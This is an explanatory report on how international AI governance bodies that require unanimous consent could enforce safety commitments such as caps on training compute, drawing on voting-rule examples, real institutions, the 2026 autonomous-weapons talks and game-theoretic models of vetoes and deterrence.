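# Enforcing safety commitments in AI bodies that require unanimous consent

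## AI bodies, unanimous consent and enforcement

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI beyond their own borders can found a joint body, agree on rules and promise one another to keep them. A safety commitment is a member's promise to limit, test, report or halt specified AI activity. Enforcement is what the body and its members do to ensure that members keep their commitments, including penalizing those that break them. But many international bodies can act only when all their members agree, so a member that has broken its commitment can block its own penalty by refusing consent.

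No AI body that combines binding safety commitments with a unanimous-consent rule has yet penalised a member. Evidence on how such a body would fare comes from draft AI agreements, AI talks in which any state can block the text, theory and laboratory experiments, and older organisations that govern trade, weapons or money. Enforcement depends heavily on exactly how a body counts agreement, and diplomats use several similar-sounding rules.

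### Five decision rules and one proposal

A hypothetical AI body has five members, A to E. A holds 45 per cent of the members' combined computing power, B 35, C 10, and D and E 5 each. They pay the body's budget in the same shares. All five have agreed to cap the computing power used in any single training run, the long computation in which a developer produces a new AI model. A then exceeds the cap. B, C and D propose to suspend A's vote for a year. Suspension is the temporary loss of a member's vote or other rights while its obligations continue. A opposes the proposal. E would like the cap respected, but it depends on A for chips and would rather keep quiet.

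Under unanimity, a decision passes only if every member entitled to vote agrees. The suspension therefore fails, and it would fail even if A agreed, because E has not agreed.

Consensus is a looser rule than unanimity. A decision passes if no member formally objects, even if some members do not support it, so E's silence no longer blocks the suspension, but A's objection still does. Both rules give every member a veto, the power to stop a decision by objecting. People often use "unanimity" and "consensus" as synonyms, and the difference matters little to the accused member, which can block a penalty under either rule. It matters much more to a nervous bystander such as E, because consensus lets it go along with a penalty without voting for it.

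Some bodies use consensus minus one, under which a decision passes unless a member other than the one accused of a breach objects. A's objection to its own suspension therefore doesn't count, and the suspension passes if E stays silent. But A can still use its chips to bargain, and a single objection from E would block the suspension.

A body can also seek consensus and use a majority vote if that fails. Suppose the vote requires two-thirds of the votes cast. If E abstains, B, C and D have three of the four votes, and the suspension passes. If E votes with A, B, C and D have three of five, or 60 per cent, and the suspension fails.

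Under reverse consensus, a measure takes effect unless all members agree to stop it. B wants the suspension, so it takes effect whatever A, C, D and E think by then.

| Decision rule | Outcome if E stays silent | Outcome if E sides with A |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Suspension fails | Suspension fails |
| Consensus | Suspension fails | Suspension fails |
| Consensus minus one | Suspension passes | Suspension fails |
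| Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Suspension passes (3 of 4) | Suspension fails (3 of 5) |
| Reverse consensus | Suspension takes effect | Suspension takes effect |

E has a twentieth of the computing power but decides the outcome under two of the five rules. Removing the violator's own veto is not enough when the violator has an ally that depends on it.

Weighted voting, in which a member's votes depend on its size or its payments, makes things worse in this body. A two-thirds majority by computing power needs 66.7 per cent. The others have 55 per cent without A and 65 per cent without B, so A and B would each have a veto, while C, D and E would have none. A simple weighted majority works better for the accusers, but only just. If E abstains, B, C and D outvote A by 50 to 45, but if E joins A, the vote is tied at 50 and the suspension fails.

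### The five links of enforcement

Enforcement has five steps: making a commitment, detecting a breach, formally determining that it occurred, choosing a measure, and carrying that measure out. The vote on a penalty comes late in this process, but a veto can block any step, and if one step fails, the others are of little use.

The commitment has to be precise enough that a member could break it. Each member can refuse to sign until the text suits it, so a member may hold out for a cap it never expects to reach. A cap on computing power also becomes outdated as developers learn to build better models with the same chips. If revising the cap requires unanimity, any member can keep the outdated one in force by refusing to discuss a revision.

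Detection depends on information that A mostly controls. Members may have to report their training runs, or the body may monitor data centres. The body may also have the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites where other members suspect a breach. If the body must approve each inspection by consensus, A can block it by objecting. If the founding text lets any one member demand an inspection, A has no vote to block it. A can still refuse to let the inspectors in, but the other members can all see that refusal.

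A finding of breach is the body's formal decision that a member has broken a commitment. Unanimity is most awkward at this step, because A must agree that it is guilty. The founders can avoid this by giving the decision to a court or a panel of experts, or by not counting A's vote. They cannot easily do without a finding, because A could then describe any penalty as a hostile act by its rivals, and E would have a respectable reason not to take part.

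Members that agree on the breach may still disagree about the measure. They could suspend A's vote, only issue a reprimand, or use conditionality, which makes access, money or computing power depend on compliance. E might accept the finding and then block any measure likely to make A stop its chip deliveries.

If carrying out the measure takes money and the members adopt the budget by unanimity, A gets another veto. Members can also simply refuse to carry out the measure, and no voting rule can prevent that. A can withhold its 45 per cent of the budget, and E can keep trading with A.

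Each extra vote is another chance to block or delay enforcement. Suppose that, leaving A's vote aside, each of the other four members would support any given step with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the rest. One vote then succeeds with a probability of 0.9⁴, about 66 per cent, while the probability that three votes in a row succeed, on the finding, the measure and the money, is about 28 per cent. The true drop would be smaller because real votes are not independent, and a government that has supported the finding will probably support the measure too. Delay alone may be enough for A, since a training run ends after weeks or months, and a body that reaches its decision afterwards is dealing with a finished model.

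### What existing AI bodies decide and impose

Most international AI bodies operating in late 2026 never have to consider penalties, because their members have made no commitments that penalties could enforce. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of models for governing AI, distinguishes institutions that build political consensus and set norms, such as the OECD, the G7 and the G20, from those that enforce standards or restrictions. Soft norms can be influential and gain adopters, but they are less specific than hard law and harder to enforce. The review leaves open whether a new AI institution should decide by consensus or by simple majority.

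The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created the United Nations' two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in their personal capacity and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and it ends in a summary by its two co-chairs. The resolution excludes military AI and contains no voting rule for the Dialogue. It also creates no binding commitment to enforce, since it gives states no duty to restrain AI developers and sets no penalty. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the two bodies, the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body", and the Panel will not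 set rules or enforce standards.

The resolution requires the co-chairs of the Dialogue's second session to consult governments in order to agree "common understandings" on priority areas, which is the closest the Dialogue comes to a joint decision. The resolution does not specify how governments are to agree. The session will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, and The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) identifies the co-chairs as the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the inclusiveness that makes the forum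 legitimate also makes it hard for countries to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

In the General Assembly, the parent of both bodies, consensus is by contrast only a habit, and no member can insist on it. The Assembly passed resolution 79/325 without a vote, as the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting shows. But when the Panel's experts came up for appointment in February 2026, the United States registered a "strong objection", called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, and asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions. The American objection would have blocked the appointments under a consensus rule, but the majority approved them and the Panel went to work. This is weak evidence about enforcement, because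 a panel of scientists can write a report without American approval, whereas a cap on training runs would do little good if the outvoted country went on training.

The Panel began without set rules for settling its own disagreements. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text, leaving the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rules of procedure. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states sets those rules and approves the summaries for policymakers. For the AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an advisory council that would approve the final report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds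 vote if necessary. Governments did not set up such a council, and the Panel's findings need no approval from the UN. Its experts seem to have leaned towards consensus anyway. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the Panel for presenting a smoothed-over agreement, with the remark that "no member endorses every point", when its task includes documenting disagreement. Seeking consensus can therefore weaken what a body says even if it has no power to impose penalties.

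The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, works by near-unanimity. Article 6 of its founding convention gives each member one vote and requires the mutual agreement of all members for decisions and recommendations. A member that abstains does not block the act, which then applies to the others but not to the abstainer. Under this rule, A in the five-member body could abstain on its own suspension, which would then not apply to it, and keep voting. The problem remains theoretical for AI. The OECD can take decisions that bind its members, but it issued its 2019 AI Principles as a recommendation, which creates no legal duty, so it has no AI commitment to enforce.

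The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which states outside Europe can join, does impose binding duties. Its parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The parties report on what they have done to a Conference of the Parties, which adopts its rules of procedure by consensus and can make recommendations. Parties in a dispute over the treaty are to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty therefore contains a commitment and, through the reports, a weak form of detection, but it does not cap training runs or give the Conference power to penalise a party.

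Government institutes that test AI models founded the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is based on a joint mission statement about research, testing and common guidance, and has no treaty, binding commitments or procedure for judging a member. Its institutes could help a good deal with detecting violations because they know how to examine a model, but they would be checking compliance with another body's rules.

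The newest body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has the most developed voting rule. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, Article 7 requires two-thirds of all members to be present in the Council, where members take decisions. The Council decides by consensus, but if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. If all 29 signatories join, the quorum would be 20, and as few as 14 votes could carry a decision against up to six objectors, so no single member has a veto. The agreement provides for only two organs, the Council and a secretariat,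 with no separate inspectorate or tribunal. The voting rule could allow a penalty despite a member's objection, but the aims Xinhua lists are cooperation and "healthy and orderly development", which include no safety commitment that would call for one.

A binding global framework is still some way off. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considers such frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, called on states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that he wants it within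 a year, that the closing text is a political appeal rather than an agreement, and that there is no evidence of a pledge from Washington or Beijing. It also reports that states had just extended their consensus-based talks on autonomous weapons to 2028.

### Why unanimity came first, and where it survives

If governments do negotiate such a framework, they will have to choose a voting rule, and past practice gives some idea of which one. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) outlines that practice. It needs careful handling because its author calls it a rough note, spent about 20 hours on it and took much of the information from conversations with language models. Its main points, however, rest on published scholarship, particularly a 1980 article by Zamora and a later statistical study by Blake and Payton.

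Early international organisations decided by unanimity because governments held that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were the first to move to majority voting. Unanimity was impractical for their routine work, their powers were narrow enough for states to give up the veto, and their staff were largely technical experts, who minded being outvoted less than diplomats did. After the First World War, the League of Nations kept unanimity for most questions, while the International Labour Organization used majority voting. After the Second World War, the founders of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank weighted votes by economic size or capital. Most of the UN adopted majority voting, but the five permanent members of the Security Council had vetoes there. In the decades that followed, about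 45 per cent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting.

These figures reflect a trade-off between two costs described by the law-and-economics scholars Posner and Sykes. Decision costs are the time and concessions it takes to get enough members to agree. Exploitation costs are what a member loses when others outvote it. Raising the required majority lowers exploitation costs but increases decision costs. Under unanimity, the extreme case, states join readily because nobody can outvote them, but then find it hard to get anything done. Forethought also lists high compliance among the strengths of unanimity, which makes sense for rules that every member has accepted. Unanimity helps less with compliance once a member has changed its mind about a rule, which is when a body needs enforcement.

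International bodies never moved entirely to majority voting. Blake and Payton found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. In Forethought's survey, the strictest rules apply to money, security and changes to the founding treaty. A body that capped training runs would probably have few members, because few countries can train the largest models. Its work would also involve security, and the cap would cost its members money. Judging by past practice, its founders would choose unanimity or something close to it.

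An AI body need not apply one voting rule to every decision. The members of ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weight their votes by contribution, which gives the European Union 45 per cent and no other member more than about 10, yet they require unanimity for the budget, new members and amendments. Under the interim agreements of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, an important decision initially needed the votes of the United States plus a further 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. After 60 days the extra share dropped to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could do without the Europeans. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it gave up some control because it wanted the public standing of an international organisation. A member with 45 per cent of an AI body's computing power would be bargaining from much the same position over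 the rule for its own breaches.

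## Why members block measures

Governments that insist on a veto usually say they want protection against bad decisions, but they also use vetoes for other purposes. An AI body would have to tell these purposes apart, because some objections are about a real fault in a measure while others only protect the member that objects. The most detailed recent evidence from an AI-related forum comes from a conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, where states met to decide whether to negotiate new law. No state was accused of a breach, so the evidence concerns vetoes on making rules, not on enforcing them.

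### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The general laws of war apply to such weapons, as Anews explains, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, has no protocol on them. The parties add protocols by consensus, which they have failed to reach before. At the 2006 review conference, according to a United Nations record, Austria's delegate noted with concern that five years of work had produced no agreement on mines other than anti-personnel mines.

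After expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the parties set up a standing group of governmental experts. Its mandate changed slowly. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the review conference in November was to decide what came next.

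Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at once and finishing them within a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites The Guardian, an overlapping coalition of 50 states had asked in October for an expert group that would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and then report a draft protocol. Anews reports that, outside the convention, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

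On the opening Monday, Russia raised a procedural objection to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so the states had to continue in informal sessions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Thursday it repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some of them to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

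*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates told one another in the corridors. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, supporters of a treaty tried a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft called for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate"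 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The United States wanted much the same result but behaved differently. Head Topics reports that Washington proposed spreading any negotiations over five years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegation had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Løvold, however, describes both countries as chipping away at the draft.

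Reports conflict on where some other governments stood. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists France and Germany with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding law. But Bot Mutiny names France and Germany among the 50 states that had asked for a strict negotiating mandate a month earlier, and a United Nations (2025) working paper on the talks lists both as co-sponsors alongside Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty. France may have moved towards a compromise, since Head Topics reports that it sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. According to RBC-Ukraine, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one.

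The adopted mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Five years of talks have made a little progress. In 2021 the task was to elaborate possible measures, then elements of an instrument, and now an instrument. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and governments will have been deploying these weapons in the meantime.

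### Reasons for a veto, and which to respect

The conference shows most clearly how military advantage can lead a state to block measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons, wants more freedom to develop them. In an AI body, military and commercial advantage would be hard to separate, because the same training run can produce a model that a company sells and an army uses. A government may weigh such interests before it signs, and other states cannot force it to join. The founders can also address part of the concern, for instance by limiting what inspectors may copy from a data centre. Once A has accepted the cap, however, the other members have restrained themselves in return for A giving up the advantage it would gain by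 breaking the cap, so A should not be able to block a measure to keep that advantage.

The simplest motive for blocking a measure is self-protection. In the UN Security Council, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. An AI body has no reason to respect a veto of this kind. Accusers can be mistaken or malicious, so the body owes an accused member some protection. A hearing, access to the evidence and an appeal would provide it without letting the member decide its own case.

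Some members block measures to protect an ally, as Hungary and Poland did when each promised to veto European Union sanctions against the other. E in the five-member body might instead block a penalty against A because it depends on A's chips. The body shouldn't respect either kind of veto, but it could make E's less likely. If B and C guaranteed E a supply of chips for as long as the dispute lasted, E would have less to fear from letting the penalty pass. It is much harder to find an offer that would persuade two governments to abandon a mutual promise when each expects to need the other's protection.

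A member may have no view on a measure and block it to obtain something else, as Hungary did when it held up EU aid for Ukraine while the EU was withholding money from Hungary. Such trades are common when governments negotiate a treaty, and they can bring in members that would otherwise stay out. They do more damage when the body is dealing with a breach. If A's training run will end in six weeks, D can demand large concessions for its consent in the fifth week, regardless of how dangerous the run is.

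Fear of precedent is harder to document, because a government worried about the next case can usually find an objection to the present one. A possible example comes from Antarctica, which states have governed by consensus for more than sixty years. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) describes a proposal to give the emperor penguin special protection as a species. In 2022 all members of the environmental committee but one supported it. China still opposed the listing in 2025, but that year it co-proposed a revised management plan for a single penguin colony. Fear of precedent would explain this behavior, but so would a belief that the wider measure was excessive. China says the listing is premature. If precedent is the real worry, careful drafting can often address it. A decision on A's breach could state which facts it rests on and leave open how other kinds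 of training run would be judged.

Of the reasons to block a measure, doubt about the evidence most deserves respect, at least when it is specific. Other members will often have to infer the size of A's training run from chip purchases, electricity use or leaks, and all three can mislead. But a member can also keep doubting after others have made every reasonable effort to answer it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina describe a proposal for marine protected areas off East Antarctica that its sponsors cut from seven areas in 2012 to three in 2015. It was still a draft in 2025, when China questioned its baseline data and Russia wanted to divide it into three proposals. An AI body could ask a doubting member to name the data that would satisfy it, then give the question to technical experts with a deadline.

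Finally, a member may sincerely think that a measure is wrong. Earlier in the weapons talks, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Russia called the phrase subjective and without any general relation to international law, and that the United States called it a new term that the laws of war did not require. A lawyer with no stake in the weapons could make both points. They also suit a state that wants fewer limits on what it can do, although Britain and Germany, which develop such weapons too, supported the phrase. When members are making rules, a body that relies on consent has to respect such an objection whatever the motive, and the objector is sometimes right. When they are enforcing a rule, the objection deserves a hearing if it concerns the penalty itself.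 For example, C might argue that suspending A will make A stop reporting its training runs. If C really objects that the cap is too low, it should propose a new cap and let the old one apply until the members agree on a change.

Members choose which reasons to state, so a body can learn more about why a member blocked a measure from what would remove the objection than from the stated reason alone. Better data should satisfy a member that doubts the evidence, and a narrower text should satisfy one that fears a precedent. In Geneva the treaty's supporters offered one concession after another, and according to Løvold, Russia held out until the mandate no longer promised negotiations or any prohibition. This fits an objection to binding rules themselves better than an objection to bad drafting. The test is imperfect, because a state that sincerely thinks existing law is sufficient would hold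 out in the same way.

### When a reason becomes a veto

A member with a strong reason to block a measure does not always block it. It may expect other members to retaliate, or it may need their consent later for something it wants more. Van Elteren and Kleshnina describe this choice with a game-theoretic model of consensus in which members support a proposal, stand aside or veto it.

A member that does not gain from supporting the proposal, and that expects no one else to block it, vetoes when

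G > βL.

G is what the member gains immediately by blocking instead of standing aside. L is what it loses later in cooperation because of the veto. The weight β equals δχ, where δ measures how much the member cares about the next round compared with the present one, and χ is the probability that a next round happens.

Suppose G = 3 and L = 4. At β = 0.9, the discounted future loss is 3.6, which is more than G, so the member stands aside. At β = 0.6, the loss is only 2.4, so the member vetoes, although it dislikes the proposal just as much in both cases. The member is indifferent at β = 0.75.

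G is a member's dislike of a measure minus what the member loses by taking a public stand, anything more it loses by vetoing, and the value of having the body reach a decision. In Van Elteren and Kleshnina's illustration, these three amounts total 1.25. If E's dislike of suspending A is 1, then E's G is −0.25, and E stands aside even if it expects the body to dissolve tomorrow. A's dislike of its own suspension is 4.25, so its G is 3, and it lets the suspension pass only if it values the future enough.

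Van Elteren and Kleshnina do not apply the model to AI, but an AI race could lower β. If the members expect one of them to build a decisively superior system soon, and expect that the winner will no longer need the others' cooperation, the probability χ of another round that matters falls. If the body votes once a year and A discounts next year's payoffs by 5 per cent (δ = 0.95), β drops below 0.75 once χ is below about 0.79. With G = 3 and L = 4, A would therefore veto its suspension if it thought there was more than about a 21 per cent chance each year that the race would end before the next vote, which corresponds to an average wait of less than five years.

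This calculation holds G and L fixed, which understates the incentive to block. L is a sum of benefits over many later rounds, so it shrinks when members expect fewer rounds. G probably grows, since a training run that A can finish unhindered is worth more near the end of a race than at the beginning. And if E expects A to win, E has more reason to stay on good terms with A than with the body, and may start to block on A's behalf. But a member that thinks the race will last for decades, or that nobody can win it, has no reason to lower β. The same voting rule could therefore produce restraint or vetoes depending on members' beliefs about AI timelines, which may differ widely.

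Van Elteren and Kleshnina also let the proposer vary how much a proposal demands, which they call its bite. Each member has a limit on the bite it will let pass. With full information, the lowest limit determines what the whole body can adopt, however many other members object. Suppose B, C and D would accept at most a year's suspension of A's vote, E would accept three months, and A would accept one week. Under consensus, the suspension can last a week. Under consensus minus one, E's limit applies instead of A's, so the suspension can last three months. Persuading D to support two years instead of one would not lengthen the suspension under either rule.

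The weapons conference followed this pattern fairly closely. About 100 states wanted a binding treaty, and they lowered their demands until Russia let a text through. The official result was a consensus, but some of those states accepted it with evident regret. One pro-treaty diplomat told Cyprus Mail that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### What passes under consensus in Antarctica

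Consensus bodies can also keep adopting decisions while avoiding the difficult ones. Van Elteren and Kleshnina looked for this pattern in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, where each voting state present can block a substantive measure. Of the 1,595 working papers that states submitted between 1991 and 2025, they compared 276 that proposed revising existing arrangements with 90 that proposed new ones. Of the revisions, 220 (80 per cent) led to an adopted instrument at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38 per cent of the new proposals. Open refusal was rare even for new proposals. The meeting postponed or referred 30 per cent of them, reached an agreement without a formal instrument on 24 per cent, and recorded a failure to agree on 7 per cent.

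One explanation, based on the model, is that a revision asks for only a little more than members have already accepted, so it may stay below every member's limit. But revisions also differ from new proposals in other ways. Many follow reviews scheduled under the treaty's rules, new proposals tend to be broader, and states can only revise something that has already passed, which selects for uncontroversial subjects. After van Elteren and Kleshnina adjusted for the type of agenda item, the period and the kind of site, the gap between revisions and new proposals fell from 42 percentage points to 28, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 41.

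The gap narrowed further over time. In a restricted sample of papers that the researchers could follow for two meetings, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new proposals led to an instrument. The adjusted gap was 10 points, and it could be zero under two other ways of classifying the papers. The researchers also noticed the pattern in the records before they measured it, so the figures illustrate the model but do not test it independently. The records rarely include a state's reasons for standing aside, and adoption does not mean that states carry out the measure. Measures on tourism insurance and environmental liability, which the meeting adopted in 2004 and 2005, have still not entered into force.

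The Antarctic comparison is mildly encouraging about an AI body's chances of updating a cap on training runs, but less so about its chances of adopting one. Founders who can agree only on a weak cap might do better to adopt it with a fixed review date than to hold out for a strong one. The drawback is delay, which matters more for a training run than for most Antarctic sites.

### When softer proposals weaken a threat

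Lowering a demand can avoid a veto, but it has a drawback if the members also rely on threats to keep one another in line. Van Elteren and Kleshnina show this with two members that take turns making proposals. A proposal with bite x raises the proposer's payoff by x and lowers the other member's by x. Vetoing lowers the responder's payoff by c = 0.5. In a single round, the responder would therefore let through any proposal with a bite of up to 0.5 and veto anything larger.

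The two members can also agree on a larger demand, x, and back it with a threat. If either departs from the arrangement, they will pass only empty instruments from then on, and both will get nothing. A responder that stands aside loses x now but collects x in the next round, when it makes the proposal, and the roles keep alternating. Standing aside is worth −x/(1 + δ) to it, while a veto is worth −0.5, so it stands aside as long as x is at most 0.5(1 + δ). For δ = 0.8, the threat raises the largest demand that can pass from 0.5 to 0.9.

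To carry out the threat, the proposer must offer an empty instrument and receive nothing. But if it is free to propose anything, it can do better by proposing a modest demand of 0.5, which the other member will accept. Both members can foresee this, so the threat is not credible and demands above 0.5 no longer pass. The members still reach an agreement in every round, but the agreements are weaker.

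A long shared future can cause a similar problem. In another version of the model, a member is supposed to punish the other by vetoing its demands, but letting a proposal through during the dispute gives the punishing member a chance to restore normal relations. When another round is likely enough, restoring relations is worth more than continuing the punishment. With the values van Elteren and Kleshnina chose, the threat to punish is credible only if the probability of another round is between about 0.22 and 0.34, provided both members follow the same rule. The threat can remain credible at higher probabilities if one member keeps making large demands during a dispute and the other gives way. A high β therefore makes A less likely to veto its suspension, but it can also make B less willing to carry out a punishment.

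Members may not notice that their threats are hollow, because they seldom have to carry them out. Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained pairs of simple learning programs to play the game for two million rounds. The pairs reached agreement 95.1 per cent of the time when another round was very likely and the programs started with no expectations about payoffs. However, only 0.3 per cent of these pairs learned rules that neither program could gain by breaking in any situation. Most of the flaws lay in situations that the programs rarely met, especially punishment. When the programs started with optimistic expectations, they agreed less often, 76.6 per cent of the time, but between 38 and 39.3 per cent of pairs passed the same check. The settings do not represent any real institution, so these percentages do not show how often governments would break their word.

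Van Elteren and Kleshnina find that the original threat can survive if members restrict what anyone may propose during a dispute, set a minimum severity for penalties, or ensure that departing from the agreed proposal leaves members worse off. In the five-member body, the founders could write the treaty so that the only possible responses to a proven breach of the cap are a year's suspension and no penalty. B could then not offer A a reprimand to avoid a dispute. The same clause would also prevent the members from choosing a month's suspension for a small or accidental breach, and E, which would not have vetoed a month's suspension, might veto a year's.

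## Whether punishment can work when everyone must agree

The threat of punishment deters a member from breaking a commitment only if the member expects to lose more later than it gains now. Game theorists study this comparison with repeated games, in which the same players decide each round whether to keep their promises. Even a very simple repeated game shows that deterrence depends heavily on whether the offender can veto the punishment.

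### What a veto does to a threat

Suppose A earns 3 (R, the reward for cooperation) in every round in which all members keep the cap on training runs. If A breaks the cap, it earns 5 (T, the temptation to cheat) in that round, because it trains a larger model while the others hold back. The others then punish A, so A earns 1 (P, the punishment payoff) in every later round. The discount factor δ again measures how much A cares about the next round, but here it also includes the chance that there is a next round.

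Keeping the cap for good is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, and breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the cap if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, for example, keeping the cap is worth 30 and breaking it only 14.

If A can veto its punishment, it goes back to earning 3 a round after the breach, so P rises to the level of R and the threshold becomes 2/2 = 1. At δ = 0.9, breaking the cap is now worth 32, against 30 for keeping it. A gains 2 from the breach and loses nothing later, so no realistic amount of patience will make it keep the cap.

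Even without A's veto, the threshold stays above 0.5, because the other members may fail to agree. If they agree on the punishment with probability p, the threshold is 1/(1 + p). The probabilities worked out earlier, 66 per cent for a single vote and 28 per cent for three votes in a row, give thresholds of 0.60 and 0.78. Delay also raises the threshold. If A can keep earning 5 for three rounds before the punishment begins, it is deterred only if its discount factor is at least 0.79. The punishment also has to last long enough. A punishment that lowers A's payoff by 2 for one round never deters it, because A gains 2 immediately and loses 2 later. Two such rounds deter it if its discount factor is at least 0.62.

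The threshold of 1 holds only if the other members go on treating A as before. They don't have to, because A's veto blocks only joint action. B can stop sharing research with A without anyone's permission. If B, C and D can push A's payoff down to 2 by acting separately, the threshold is 0.67 despite A's veto. In most repeated games, however, players punish a cheat by cheating too. In an AI body, B would then also train above the cap, which would add to the danger the cap was meant to reduce. The members need a punishment that hurts A without making everyone less safe, which is why joint measures such as suspension are attractive.

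### The case for unanimity

Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that governments keep choosing unanimity, despite the damage a veto can do, because enforcement is weak. The American Economic Review published their model in 2006.

Their argument starts from the fact that most international organisations have no outside authority that can force a government to comply. (Members of a consortium of companies can go to court.) A government therefore carries out a decision only if refusing would leave it worse off. A government that voted for a joint action already wants to carry it out, so a unanimous decision needs coordination but no enforcement. Under majority voting, the outvoted governments have to act against their interests, and they may refuse. If members are too impatient to put up with being outvoted, the organisation does better to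 act only when everyone agrees.

In the model, the members face a series of proposals for joint action, such as raising a common tariff. An action works only if every member takes part, in which case each receives a benefit B. A member's cost is either low (θL, less than B) or high (θH, more than B), and only that member knows which. The members vote, and then each decides whether to act. If anyone refuses to carry out an adopted decision, the members never act jointly again. An outvoted member loses θH − B by complying, so it complies only if

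θH − B ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]U,

where U is the average amount a member gains per round from belonging to the organisation.

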